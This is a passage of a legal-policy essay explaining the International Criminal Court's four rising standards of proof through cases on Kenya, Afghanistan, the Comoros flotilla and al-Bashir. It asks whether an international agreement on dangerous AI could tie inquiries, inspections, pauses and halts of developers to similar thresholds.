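# Rising standards of proof at the International Criminal Court, and whether staged responses to dangerous AI could follow them

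## The Court's four stages and what a standard of proof does

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. It opened in 2002 and has 125 member states. Under its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, a case must pass four tests of evidence, one each before an investigation, an arrest, a trial and a conviction. Each test requires more convincing evidence than the last and allows the Court to do more to the suspect. Governments responding to dangerous artificial intelligence would also have a range of measures, from requesting documents to closing a project, and would often have to choose among them before the facts were clear. The Court's stages are an example of how to make that kind of choice, though they come from criminal law.

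### The Court and how a situation reaches it

Genocide means killing, or certain other acts, "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and deportation when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians and the perpetrator knows of the attack. War crimes are serious violations of the law of armed conflict, such as the wilful killing of protected persons and the use of children under fifteen as soldiers. Only leaders can commit aggression, which means planning or launching a use of force against another state in manifest violation of the United Nations Charter. For all four crimes, the Court's judges must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or if the case is not grave enough.

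The Prosecutor gathers the evidence and brings the cases, independently of the judges. The Court's eighteen judges sit in three kinds of chamber. A Pre-Trial Chamber, usually of three judges, rules on investigations, warrants and charges. A Trial Chamber of three hears the evidence and decides on guilt and sentence. The Appeals Chamber of five can reverse or amend a verdict or order a new trial. Under Article 39 of the Statute, no judge who took part in the pre-trial phase of a case may sit on its trial, so different judges decide whether the evidence is enough for a trial and whether it is enough for a conviction.

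Member states elect the judges and the Prosecutor through the Assembly of States Parties, which the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) describes as the Court's "management oversight and legislative body". They can also dismiss either, and in July 2026, 82 of the 125 members voted to remove the Prosecutor, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026).

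Lawyers at the Court distinguish a situation, such as a whole war or a campaign of killings, from a case against a named person. A situation can reach the Prosecutor in three ways:

- A member state refers it.
- The United Nations Security Council refers it, using its powers to deal with threats to peace.
- The Prosecutor takes it up on his or her own initiative, on information that may come from anyone, and then needs permission from a Pre-Trial Chamber to investigate.

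When a member state or the Prosecutor starts the process, the Court can normally act only if the crimes took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. The Security Council can refer a situation without such a link, as it did with Darfur, in Sudan, and with Libya. Under Article 16 of the Statute, the Council can also suspend any investigation or prosecution for twelve months and renew the suspension. It doesn't have to make any finding about the evidence to do either.

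The Court's output is small. In *What is the International Criminal Court?*, written for Reuters, van den Berg (2026) counted 34 cases and 68 arrest warrants, and put the Court's 2026 budget at about €196 million. The Court has no police force, so it depends on states to make arrests. In *Presentation of the Court’s Annual Report to the United Nations*, the Court's President, Tomoko Akane (2026), counted 32 publicly known warrants that had not been carried out. In October 2025, twenty years after the Security Council referred the situation in Darfur, the Court convicted the Janjaweed commander Abd-Al-Rahman of crimes there, its first conviction from a Council referral. Akane also reported that six states had given notice of withdrawal within the reporting period, and that the United States had imposed sanctions on the Court as an institution on 9 October 2026.

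### What must be proved, by whom, and how convincingly

The definition of a crime, the burden of proof and the standard of proof are different but easily confused. The case of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, helps to distinguish them. He is charged with murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity over his "war on drugs", and he denies the charges.

The legal definition of the crime determines what the prosecutor must prove. Besides the killings themselves, the prosecutor must show that they were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, that the attack followed from the policy of a state or an organisation, and that Duterte knew of the attack and was responsible for the killings in one of the ways the Statute lists.

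The burden of proof determines which side must supply the evidence and loses if that evidence falls short. At the ICC, the Prosecutor bears this burden. Duterte can stay silent throughout, and the judges cannot hold his silence against him. Article 67 protects an accused person from "any reversal of the burden of proof".

The standard of proof, or threshold, is how convincing the evidence must be before a decision-maker may take a given step, and it rises as a case moves on. In April 2026 a Pre-Trial Chamber confirmed all the charges against Duterte and sent him to trial. Courthouse News explained that the judges had decided whether the case cleared the bar to move forward, not whether he was guilty. The trial, which Akane said would open on 30 November 2026, concerns the same crimes, and the burden of proof is still on the prosecution, but the threshold is higher. An acquittal would therefore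 not show that the judges who confirmed the charges had made a mistake, because they applied a lower threshold.

Any threshold is a compromise between two kinds of error. A court that cannot be certain may act against a person who did nothing, which is a false alarm, or fail to act against a person who committed the crime, which is a missed danger. The second term better suits harm that has yet to happen, but a suspect at large may go on killing. The states that drew up the Statute considered both errors. In the preamble they declared themselves determined "to put an end to impunity", and in Article 85 they gave anyone unlawfully arrested or detained an enforceable right to compensation.

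For a given body of evidence, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only better evidence reduces both. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad each error would be, which varies a good deal from stage to stage. A fruitless investigation wastes money and may damage someone's reputation. A mistaken arrest can jail a person for years, and a mistaken conviction can bring a sentence of up to thirty years or, for the gravest crimes, life.

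A second reason to start with a low standard is that the Prosecutor gathers the evidence for the later stages by investigating. If opening an investigation required as much proof as a conviction, the Prosecutor could investigate only what other people had already proved.

### The four thresholds side by side

| Stage | Article | Wording of the threshold | Who decides | Is the suspect heard? | What the decision permits |
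|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | 15 and 53 | "reasonable basis to proceed" | The Prosecutor after a referral; otherwise the Prosecutor with the permission of the Pre-Trial Chamber | No; often there is no named suspect yet | Inquiry: collecting evidence, questioning witnesses |
| Arrest warrant or summons | 58 | "reasonable grounds to believe" | The Pre-Trial Chamber, on the Prosecutor's application | No | Arrest and detention, or an order to appear |
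| Confirming the charges | 61 | "substantial grounds to believe" | The Pre-Trial Chamber, by majority | Yes; the suspect may object, challenge the evidence and present evidence | Trial |
| Conviction | 66 | "beyond reasonable doubt" | The Trial Chamber, by majority if the judges cannot agree | Yes, with full rights of defence | Punishment |

Before deciding whether to investigate, the Prosecutor carries out a preliminary examination, which falls below the first row. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC preliminary examinations*, information from individuals or non-governmental organisations can be enough to start one. At this stage the Prosecutor may request information from states and other reliable sources and take testimony in The Hague. The Statute sets no threshold of proof for any of these steps.

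What the evidence must show also changes from stage to stage. To open an investigation, the Prosecutor needs a reasonable basis to believe that a crime within the Court's jurisdiction "has been or is being committed", no matter who committed it. A warrant requires grounds to believe that a particular person committed such a crime. At the confirmation hearing, the judges consider each charge separately and may send some to trial and refuse others. The requirements therefore rise partly by becoming more specific, and a Prosecutor with overwhelming evidence of a massacre may still have no grounds for an arrest warrant.

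The Court's decisions also depend on conditions other than proof. Even with reasonable grounds to believe that a person is guilty, the judges may issue a warrant only if arrest appears necessary to bring the suspect to trial, to protect the investigation or the proceedings, or to stop the suspect from continuing the crime. If a summons would be enough to make the person appear, they can issue that instead. When deciding whether to open an investigation, the Prosecutor must consider whether national courts are already dealing with the matter, and whether there are substantial reasons to think that an investigation would not serve the interests of justice.

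The suspect's role also grows. Bradfield (2026), in *Pre-Trial, Trial & Appeals at the ICC*, describes the application for a warrant as confidential and *ex parte*, so the judges hear only the Prosecutor. Otherwise the suspect could learn of the application and flee. At the confirmation hearing the defence can challenge the evidence, but the Prosecutor may still rely on documents and summaries and need not call the witnesses who will testify at trial. At trial the accused can have those witnesses questioned, and the judges may base their verdict only on evidence that the parties have submitted and discussed in front of them. Evidence that seemed strong in documents and summaries therefore faces a higher standard of proof and questioning by the defence at the same time, and if it fails, it can be hard to tell which was the cause.

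The Court makes an exception for suspects whom nobody can find. In September 2025, Bradfield notes, it held a confirmation hearing without Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader who has been at large since 2005; a lawyer represented him. Article 63 requires the accused to be present at trial, so Kony's case cannot go further until somebody arrests him, however strong the evidence against him may be.

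The early decisions are also easier to undo than the verdict. The Prosecutor can try again with new facts after a Pre-Trial Chamber refuses to authorise an investigation or declines to confirm a charge. Judges must periodically review a suspect's detention before trial, and a warrant lapses for any charge that fails at the confirmation hearing. Either side may appeal the verdict, but once an acquittal is final, Article 20 of the Statute bars the Court from trying the person again for the same conduct. A convicted person can still ask for a revision if important new evidence turns up, but the Prosecutor has no such remedy against an acquittal. The Court can therefore correct a wrongful conviction (a false alarm) after appeals have ended, but not a wrongful acquittal (a missed danger).

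### Thresholds without definitions

The Statute names these thresholds but does not define them. The definitions of the crimes run to many pages, and Article 9 provides for a supplementary text, the Elements of Crimes, to help judges interpret them, but the thresholds have nothing comparable. No article explains how much more a "substantial" ground is than a "reasonable" one, or attaches a percentage to either. The wording does not even make clear that a "reasonable basis" is less than "reasonable grounds", which judges settled in a ruling on Kenya. Judges also had to settle whether Articles 15 and 53 contain one threshold or two. The legal commentary in Case Matrix Network's *Article 53* records a Pre-Trial Chamber's view that it would be illogical to separate them.

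Ramsden and Chung (2015) call the threshold for a warrant "unreasonably unclear" in the subtitle of *Reasonable grounds to believe*. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has a similar problem. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) takes proof beyond reasonable doubt to mean proof to near-certainty, but treats several other formulas, including "proof in a convincing manner", as different wordings of a few basic standards. Different words in a judgment or a treaty are therefore weak evidence of different thresholds. The four phrases used at the ICC do mark four levels, but largely because judges have read them that way, case by case and not always in agreement. Copying the phrases into another treaty would therefore achieve little unless the treaty also gave some body the authority to interpret them.

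An international agreement on AI could also have stages. Its members might begin with an inquiry, in which an agency asks a developer for records, and then move to an inspection of the data centre. Next they might impose a pause, which stops training temporarily while inspectors check the facts, and finally a halt, which has no fixed end. Each stage would generally burden the developer more than the one before, much as an arrest burdens a suspect more than an investigation does.

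The ICC's thresholds are an imperfect fit for AI because they all concern crimes that people have committed or are committing, whereas an AI agency would often have to judge what a system might do next. The Statute comes closest to this when it allows an arrest to stop a suspect from continuing a crime, but even then there must be reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect has already committed one. Could an AI regime still attach inquiry, inspection, pause and halt to rising thresholds, and what would someone have to prove at each?

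## Opening an investigation: a reasonable basis to proceed

The first threshold, a "reasonable basis to proceed", has the same wording however a situation reaches the Court. But a Prosecutor who acts without a referral needs a Pre-Trial Chamber to agree that this basis exists. Most disputes at this stage have been about how closely the judges should check the Prosecutor's work.

### From first reports to an investigation

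The Statute sets no deadline for the preliminary examination. It lasted almost two years for Kenya and about eleven for Afghanistan. At the end, the Prosecutor must apply the three tests in Article 53(1), which concern jurisdiction, admissibility and the interests of justice.

Jurisdiction requires a reasonable basis to believe that someone has committed one of the Court's crimes, and it depends on the date of the crime as well as the place or the perpetrator's nationality. Kenya joined the Court in 2005, so the judges could consider only crimes committed on or after 1 June of that year.

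Admissibility depends on gravity and on what national authorities are already doing. It is hard to judge before anyone has investigated, because the Statute's test applies to a "case" and there is no case yet. In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute on the Authorization* (2010), which concerned Kenya, the judges therefore assessed potential cases, meaning the groups of people and the incidents on which the Prosecutor would probably focus. If national authorities have done nothing about those people and incidents, the judges do not need to ask whether the authorities are unwilling or unable to act. Gravity depends on the scale and nature of the crimes, how the perpetrators carried them out and the effect on victims, so a crime with few victims can still be grave enough.

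The Prosecutor must make a positive finding on jurisdiction and admissibility, but doesn't have to show that an investigation would serve the interests of justice. That test stops an investigation only if there are "substantial reasons" to believe that it would not serve them.

The procedure depends on how the situation reached the Court. After a referral, Article 53(1), which Case Matrix Network reproduces in its commentary, provides that the Prosecutor "shall" investigate "unless" there is no reasonable basis to proceed. The default is therefore to investigate, and the judges have a say only if the Prosecutor refuses. The state or the Security Council that made the referral can then ask the judges to review the refusal, and the judges can ask the Prosecutor to reconsider. If the Prosecutor refuses solely because an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, the judges can also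 review the refusal on their own initiative, and it takes effect only if they confirm it.

When there is no referral, Article 15(3) requires the Prosecutor to send the judges a request for authorisation with the supporting material. Victims may also write to the judges. Under Article 15(4), the judges must authorise the investigation if they too find a reasonable basis to proceed and the case "appears to fall within the jurisdiction of the Court".

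### The Kenya decision of March 2010

This extra step was the condition for letting the Prosecutor act alone, a power that Chigowe's *The ICC and the situation in Afghanistan* counts among the revolutionary aspects of the Statute. According to the ICC judges' Kenya decision, dozens of states at the 1998 Rome conference wanted a Prosecutor who would not have to wait for governments. Others were opposed, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Kenya. People on both sides worried that politics would damage the Court's credibility. A few months before the conference, Argentina and Germany had proposed that the Prosecutor should need the judges' permission, and the Kenya judges considered that proposal decisive in getting Article 15 accepted.

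Judges first gave such permission in March 2010, for an investigation into the violence around Kenya's general election of December 2007. Supporters of the two main parties had attacked members of ethnic groups presumed to support the other side, and the police had shot several hundred people. Estimates of the death toll in the two months after the vote ranged from 1,133 to 1,220, and up to 350,000 people had fled their homes.

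Nobody had yet defined the threshold, so the judges defined it as "a sensible or reasonable justification for a belief" that a crime within the Court's jurisdiction had taken place or was taking place. They called this the lowest standard of proof in the Statute and gave several reasons for it. A preliminary examination can't be expected to produce "comprehensive" or "conclusive" information. The Prosecutor has far weaker powers before an investigation than during one. And an arrest warrant, the next step up, takes away a particular person's liberty, whereas opening an investigation decides nothing about any individual.

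In the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, the Appeals Chamber had held that the Prosecutor could obtain an arrest warrant if guilt was one reasonable conclusion among several. The Kenya judges reasoned that, since an investigation requires less than a warrant, the Prosecutor's information "certainly need not point towards only one conclusion".

The Prosecutor took most of that information from reports by Human Rights Watch, Kenya's National Commission on Human Rights, United Nations bodies and the Waki Commission, an official Kenyan inquiry into the violence. The number of deaths was easy to support, but it was harder to show that the attacks followed from the policy of a state or an organisation, which is required for crimes against humanity. On that point the judges drew inferences from the reports. Politicians and businessmen had reportedly met to discuss driving out the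 Kikuyu, an ethnic group, and young men had received money and weapons. Raiders came from several directions at once or fought in shifts, and in two towns they went from door to door looking for members of particular communities. The judges accepted that some of the violence was spontaneous but found that local leaders, businessmen, politicians and police officers had planned or directed a number of the attacks.

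No defence lawyer challenged any of this, and the reports often repeated what unnamed people had said. The judges also set aside one element of the crime, the perpetrator's knowledge of the wider attack, because there was no suspect whose knowledge they could assess.

One of the three judges, Hans-Peter Kaul, would have refused. He agreed that the threshold was low, but warned against letting "any information, of even fragmentary nature" satisfy it merely because it was low. He did not doubt that people had committed terrible crimes in Kenya, but he thought the material did not show the necessary policy, so these were ordinary crimes for Kenyan courts to try. The majority thought that a group unconnected to any state could have such a policy if, among other things, it was organised and capable enough, whereas Kaul required something more like a state. The judges had the same documents and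 accepted the same low standard of proof, but reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about what had to be proved.

### Is it really the lowest threshold?

Ventura (2013), in *The 'reasonable basis to proceed' threshold in the Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire*, argues that the Kenya judges' definition of this supposedly lower standard is practically indistinguishable from the test for an arrest warrant. He has a point, because the judges borrowed the Appeals Chamber's explanation of the warrant test and said that an investigation needs less, but never said how much less. It is hard to imagine facts that would give a "sensible or reasonable justification" for a belief but not "reasonable grounds" for it.

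Ventura also doubts that the standard for opening an investigation must be lower because the Prosecutor has weaker powers at that stage. In Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, the Prosecutor met the threshold without fully using even the powers available in a preliminary examination. Ventura would apply the same standard to opening an investigation and issuing a warrant, but only a warrant requires evidence that "pins" the crime on a particular person.

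On this view, the Prosecutor must meet the same standard of proof at the Court's first two stages but must show different things. This difference is easier to apply than a difference in standard, because judges can tell more reliably whether a document names a suspect than whether a ground is "reasonable" or slightly less than that. An AI agreement could work the same way. Inspectors might need credible signs that someone in a country was running a forbidden training project before they could ask questions, and equally credible signs about a particular data centre before they could enter it.

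### A light screen or a real check

Judges who must authorise an investigation can see their task in two ways. The first is to act as a light screen, rejecting baseless requests and passing the rest. The Kenya majority described the purpose of Article 15(4) in roughly this way, as keeping out "unwarranted, frivolous, or politically motivated investigations". There are good reasons for this approach. The judges have no investigators of their own and see only what the Prosecutor and the victims send them. Opening an investigation punishes nobody, and other judges and higher thresholds will protect anyone the Prosecutor later accuses. The Prosecutor also has to plan and pay for the work, and is therefore better placed to choose among situations.

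The other view is that the judges should be a real check on the Prosecutor. Governments that feared a too-powerful Prosecutor accepted the power to act without a referral because judges would control it. Kaul pointed out that if the judges approve requests too easily, nobody independent will properly examine whether the Court has jurisdiction until the Prosecutor asks for a warrant, perhaps years later. He thought this would reduce the Pre-Trial Chamber to "a mere rubber-stamping instance". He also feared that a Court that took on too much would end up choosing its situations arbitrarily, to the dismay of the victims it passed over.

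#### Afghanistan

The most important test of the stronger view was the Afghanistan case. In November 2017 the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked to investigate killings by the Taliban and torture by Afghan forces, American soldiers and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). She and her staff supplied 806 items of supporting material, totaling more than 20,000 pages. Much of it came from the United Nations mission in Afghanistan and from committees of the United States Senate. The judges also received 699 submissions on behalf of victims, 680 of them in favor of an investigation.

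In the ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute on the Authorisation* (2019), three judges unanimously refused to authorise an investigation. One of them was Tomoko Akane, now the Court's President. The judges nevertheless found the sources credible and accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe that the incidents had occurred. They held that the Court had no jurisdiction over the alleged torture of people whom the CIA had captured outside Afghanistan, but found that the remaining potential cases met the tests of jurisdiction and admissibility.

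The judges refused to authorise the investigation because they found it would not serve the interests of justice. They held that an investigation does so only if it seems likely to lead to prosecutions within a reasonable time, and this one looked "inevitably doomed to failure". Many of the crimes were more than ten years old. Governments had given the Prosecutor little help even with the preliminary examination, and political changes since then had made their help harder to count on. The judges also expected that the investigation would take money from others with better prospects, and that its failure would leave victims frustrated and perhaps hostile to the Court.

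A prosecutor with a limited budget can sensibly consider these things, but the legal basis for letting the judges decide on them was weaker. The test in Article 53 is whether there are substantial reasons to believe that an investigation would *not* serve justice, and the Kenya judges had concluded that they had nothing to review unless the Prosecutor said there were. The 2019 judges instead required the Prosecutor to show that an investigation would serve justice. Their reasoning also meant that a government could improve its chances of avoiding an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

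On 5 March 2020 the Appeals Chamber reversed the refusal and itself authorised the investigation. In *The Significance of the ICC Appeals Chamber’s Ruling in the Afghanistan Situation*, Trahan (2020) considers the judgment important partly because it confirmed that the Prosecutor evaluates the interests of justice. The appeal judges also criticised the earlier reasoning on that point as speculative. They held that, under Article 15(4), a Pre-Trial Chamber decides only whether there is a factual basis for believing that crimes took place and whether the potential cases appear to fall within the Court's jurisdiction. This gave pre-trial judges less to decide than even the Kenya majority had assumed, since that majority had also checked admissibility. When the Prosecutor asked in 2021 to investigate killings in the Philippines, the judges had only those two matters to decide.

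The Appeals Chamber also widened what an authorisation covers. The 2019 judges would have confined the Prosecutor to the incidents in the request and others closely linked to them, because they thought anything broader would be a "blank cheque". The Appeals Chamber rejected this limit, since part of the purpose of an investigation is to find relevant incidents the Prosecutor doesn't yet know about.

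Under Article 18, a state can ask the Prosecutor to defer to its own investigation of the same crimes, and the Afghan government did so within weeks of the investigation opening. Judges did not let the Prosecutor resume until 31 October 2022 (ICC, 2022), after the Taliban had taken over the country. The 2019 judges were therefore right to expect delay and poor cooperation. But the investigation did not fail entirely, because the Court has since issued warrants for two Taliban leaders.

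#### The Comoros flotilla

In the Comoros dispute the roles were reversed, and judges pressed for an investigation that the Prosecutor did not want. In May 2010 Israeli soldiers boarded a flotilla trying to break the naval blockade of Gaza. Ten people on one ship, the *Mavi Marmara*, died. The Court had jurisdiction because the ship was registered in the Comoros, a member state. The Comoros referred the matter in 2013.

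Bensouda found a reasonable basis to believe that Israeli soldiers had committed war crimes on board. But in November 2014 she declined to investigate because she thought any resulting case would not be grave enough. At the Comoros' request, a Pre-Trial Chamber reviewed her decision, and in July 2015 two of its three judges asked her to reconsider. They thought she had underestimated the gravity of the crimes. They also held that if the information supports several plausible accounts of what happened, the Prosecutor should investigate to find out which is true. The third judge, Péter Kovács, dissented and argued for a much more limited review.

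Bensouda again refused to open an investigation in 2017. The Appeals Chamber ruled in September 2019 that she had to reconsider properly and accept the judges' reading of the law, but that the judges could not tell her how much weight to give the facts and that the final decision was hers. She refused a third time that December. In ICC (2020), the judges reviewed Article 53(1), the threshold and gravity again, and let her refusal stand.

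After these two disputes, the judges can block an investigation that the Prosecutor wants to open without a referral if the facts or the jurisdiction are lacking, but they can't force the Prosecutor to open one they think is justified, at least where the disagreement is about gravity. Judicial control at this stage therefore protects against false alarms much better than against missed dangers. This made sense to governments whose main fear in 1998 was a reckless Prosecutor. It would suit an AI agency less well if the greater risk was an inspector reluctant to confront a powerful state.

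### Why start so low?

The main defence of a low threshold is that the Prosecutor has to investigate to get better evidence, because the Prosecutor has much greater powers once an investigation opens. Article 54 then allows the Prosecutor to collect and examine evidence and to question suspects, victims and witnesses, and member states have a duty to help. During a preliminary examination, the Prosecutor mostly has to rely on voluntary cooperation. In Afghanistan, according to Bensouda's submissions, even neutral, low-impact steps proved impossible. If the judges demanded firm proof at this point, those best at hiding what they had done would be most likely to benefit. The majority in the Comoros case relied on the same idea when it treated conflicting accounts as a reason to investigate.

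Ventura's objection doesn't refute this defence. He thinks the standard should be the same as for a warrant, but he still wants the Prosecutor to have full investigative powers before having to produce evidence against an individual.

The defence has limits. The ICC judges in the Afghanistan case argued that baseless or hopeless investigations can interfere with people's rights, and the money spent on them cannot be recovered. Kaul's criticism is harder to answer. The Prosecutor had suggested that an investigation in Kenya might supply whatever was still missing from the proof of an organised policy. Kaul replied that the Court had no authority over the killings without such a policy, so the Prosecutor needed adequate material on it before starting. Some gaps in the evidence are a reason to investigate, but on his view this one was a reason to doubt the Court's authority to do so. His answer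 seems right in principle, although the Kenya majority could fairly say that the reports of planning meetings and payments were adequate material for so early a stage.

A low threshold also doesn't guarantee that an investigation starts early. The information about Afghanistan was good enough to satisfy the judges in 2019, but much of it had been public for years. The judges noted that nobody had asked them during that time for measures to preserve evidence, and they doubted that much of the evidence would still be available. A deadline for the preliminary examination would have done more to prevent this than any change to the standard of proof.

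## Issuing an arrest warrant: reasonable grounds to believe

Once an investigation is open, the Prosecutor can ask a Pre-Trial Chamber to order the arrest of a named person. Under Article 58(1) of the Statute, the judges must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to believe the person has committed a crime within the Court's jurisdiction, and that the arrest appears necessary. Hall and Ryngaert (2015), in the legal commentary *Article 58*, explain that if both conditions are met, the judges have to issue the warrant. They can't refuse it for political reasons or issue one that the Prosecutor hasn't requested.

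### When is an arrest necessary?

Any one of the Statute's three reasons for an arrest is enough. In finding that a suspect may not appear at trial, judges have cited the suspect's political position, foreign contacts and money, the long sentence that a conviction could bring, and a refusal to recognise the Court. To order an arrest because a suspect could obstruct the investigation or the proceedings, judges need only reasonable grounds to believe that this could happen, even if the suspect has not yet interfered with anything. Grave charges are not enough on their own, because nearly everyone before the Court faces them. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, an earlier court, let some people accused of the worst crimes stay free until trial.

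The third reason, to stop the suspect from continuing the crime or committing a related one, was a late addition to the Statute. An early draft by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, allowed a suspect's provisional arrest only if the suspect might otherwise be unavailable for trial. The final text also lets judges order an arrest to protect people who may become victims.

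It also lets them do so without much certainty about what will happen. Hall and Ryngaert explain that because the Statute says the arrest must appear necessary, the judges ask whether further crimes are possible, not inevitable. They decide on the information they have at the time, so if the arrest later proves unnecessary, the warrant was still properly issued.

The judges therefore apply two standards in one decision. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect has committed a crime, but only a possibility that the suspect will commit more. Without the first standard, they could order the arrest of almost anyone who commands an army, since almost any commander might commit a crime in the future. But a general who seems to have organised a massacre, and who still commands the soldiers who carried it out, is an obvious danger.

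An AI agreement could use the same combination against a developer that had already broken a rule, for example by secretly training a model above an agreed size. Inspectors would need reasonable grounds to believe that the breach had happened, but they could order a pause based on the possibility that it would continue. This approach would not work against a developer that had kept every rule and was about to build something dangerous.

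A summons is a milder alternative that orders the suspect to appear on a given date. The judges can attach conditions that restrict the suspect's liberty, short of detention, if national law provides for them. The evidence of guilt must be as strong as for a warrant, but the judges expect the suspect to come without being arrested. In March 2011, for example, they summoned six Kenyans, including the future president Uhuru Kenyatta, over the violence after the 2007 election. The Court can thus choose between a harsher and a milder measure under the same standard of proof, depending on whether the milder one would be enough.

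### The genocide charges against Omar al-Bashir

The Court's most important ruling on reasonable grounds concerned Sudan's president, al-Bashir. In July 2008 the Prosecutor asked for a warrant against him for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in Darfur. The alleged victims belonged to the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa ethnic groups. On 4 March 2009 the judges issued a warrant for war crimes and crimes against humanity, so al-Bashir faced arrest even though they refused, by two votes to one, to include genocide (ICC 2009).

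The genocide charges depended on whether al-Bashir intended to destroy these groups. The Prosecutor had no direct evidence of that intent, so he asked the judges to infer it from nine factors, including the pattern of the attacks, official statements and documents, and attempts to hide the crimes.

The majority found other explanations for this evidence. A government might hide its crimes because they were war crimes, even if it had not planned a genocide. A secret 1992 intelligence bulletin about keeping the Fur out of important government posts was, at most, a sign of discrimination. Government forces had often surrounded villages or arrived in large numbers, yet in most attacks the great majority of the inhabitants were neither killed nor injured. The forces had not tried to stop people from fleeing to refugee camps in Chad. They had obstructed humanitarian aid most in the first year of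 the war, and access to the camps improved greatly after July 2004. The majority concluded that the genocide charges had to fail because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable explanation of the evidence.

This test came partly from the Prosecutor. He stated in his application that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but added in a footnote that the lower standard of reasonable grounds would apply at this stage. The majority tried to combine the two by requiring that the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence be "the existence of reasonable grounds to believe" that there was such intent.

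That formula may mean only that the judges must be sure that reasonable grounds exist, which is roughly what Article 58 requires when it says that they must be "satisfied". Two Sudanese organisations that took part in the later appeal defended the decision on this basis. But the formula may also mean that the judges must be sure of the intent itself. The majority expressed this stricter meaning when it went on to say that the application must fail if genocidal intent was "only one of several reasonable conclusions".

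Judge Anita Ušacka dissented. She thought genocidal intent only had to be one reasonable inference, and she found that it was. In her view, the majority was in effect requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2009), the appeal brief, likewise argued that the majority had named the right standard and then applied a higher one. The Prosecutor also argued that direct evidence of a person's state of mind is rare, and that demanding full proof so early could endanger witnesses.

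In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010), all five appeal judges agreed that the majority had made an error of law. To show that genocidal intent is the only reasonable conclusion, the Prosecutor must rule out every other one, which leaves no reasonable doubt. The majority had therefore applied the standard for a conviction to an arrest. The appeal judges said that certainty is necessary only at trial, when the Prosecutor has had a chance to submit more evidence. They drew on the European Court of Human Rights, which allows an arrest if the facts would satisfy an objective observer that the person "may have committed the offence".

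The Prosecutor had asked the appeal judges to rule themselves that there were reasonable grounds for a genocide charge. They declined and sent the question back to the Pre-Trial Chamber. In July 2010 the Chamber applied the lower standard and issued a second warrant, for genocide.

The majority's best argument was a precedent from the International Court of Justice, which had declined to infer genocidal intent from years of mass killing, rape and deportation in Bosnia, except in the massacre at Srebrenica. But that ruling was a final judgment. It is good evidence that genocide is hard to prove at that stage, but it doesn't show that a suspicion of genocide is unreasonable when judges are deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant.

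### One set of facts, two inferences

To see the difference, suppose a colonel orders his troops at dawn to close every road out of a village. An hour later, other soldiers from his brigade enter the village and shoot forty people. He may have closed the roads to trap the villagers, or he may have been trying to catch rebels hiding there and not known that anyone would shoot civilians. Suppose both explanations are reasonable.

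Under the 2009 test, the judges would have to refuse a warrant, because the colonel's guilt is not the only reasonable explanation. Under the 2010 ruling, they could find reasonable grounds, because his guilt is one reasonable explanation. They would then ask whether his arrest was necessary. If the Prosecutor took only this evidence to trial, the judges would have to acquit him. To convict him, they would need evidence that ruled out the innocent explanation, such as a recording of him telling the soldiers that nobody would be able to escape.

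The lower threshold would still protect some suspects. If the only evidence against the colonel was that he served in the same province, nobody could reasonably infer that he had planned the shooting. His guilt might also stop being a reasonable explanation if investigators found his written order to let civilians through the roadblocks.

AI inspectors would often face this kind of evidence. A company that bought far more chips than its declared projects needed might be training a forbidden model or planning to rent the chips out. Under the 2010 ruling's approach, the purchase could justify an inspection to find out which was true, but not a lasting halt.

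### Is the threshold too unclear?

Ramsden and Chung consider the threshold for a warrant unreasonably unclear, and much supports that view. The Statute requires grounds to believe that the person "has committed" a crime, whereas the European Court's test, which the appeal judges found instructive, is whether the person *may* have committed one. Believing that someone is guilty requires more justification than believing that they may be. The 2010 ruling does not make clear how much more than a suspicion the Prosecutor needs.

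The Prosecutor and judges at the Court have disagreed on where this threshold ranks. In the al-Bashir appeal, the Prosecutor called "reasonable grounds to believe" the lowest standard of proof in the Statute. In March 2010, less than two months after the appeal judgment, the judges in the Kenya case said the lowest was the standard for opening an investigation.

Judges have also reached opposite conclusions about the same armed group. In September 2010 a Pre-Trial Chamber found reasonable grounds to believe that the FDLR, a Rwandan militia in eastern Congo, had a policy of attacking civilians in 2009. In July 2012 another Pre-Trial Chamber found no reasonable grounds to believe this. It issued a warrant against the militia's commander, Sylvestre Mudacumura, for war crimes but not for crimes against humanity, which require such a policy.

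Each of these points has a good reply. The judges in 2012 had much more evidence about the FDLR than those in 2010, and Hall and Ryngaert treat the case as an example of judges deciding on the evidence in front of them. If more evidence could never defeat a suspicion, there would be little reason to gather it. The Prosecutor also needs facts that would persuade an objective observer, not just a hunch, while the judges may not ask for the proof needed to confirm charges or convict. Most legal systems use the phrase "reasonable grounds", and their courts manage without an exact definition. Nobody could calculate whether the evidence against al-Bashir made genocide 30 or 40 per cent likely, so a percentage would only look more precise.

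Suspects can challenge the evidence before any trial, so defenders of the threshold can also argue that a mistaken warrant is open to correction. This argument is weak because the challenge usually comes only after an arrest, and many suspects remain at large for years while the accusation stands unanswered.

Ramsden and Chung seem right to complain about the wording, but clearer wording would probably not have prevented the dispute over al-Bashir. The majority quoted the correct standard but went wrong in deciding how an inference could meet it, and the appeal judges corrected this by ruling on actual evidence. The drafters of an AI agreement could therefore attach worked examples to each threshold, showing which kinds of evidence would be enough and which would not, and let an appeal body add more.

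### The evidence against the Taliban leaders

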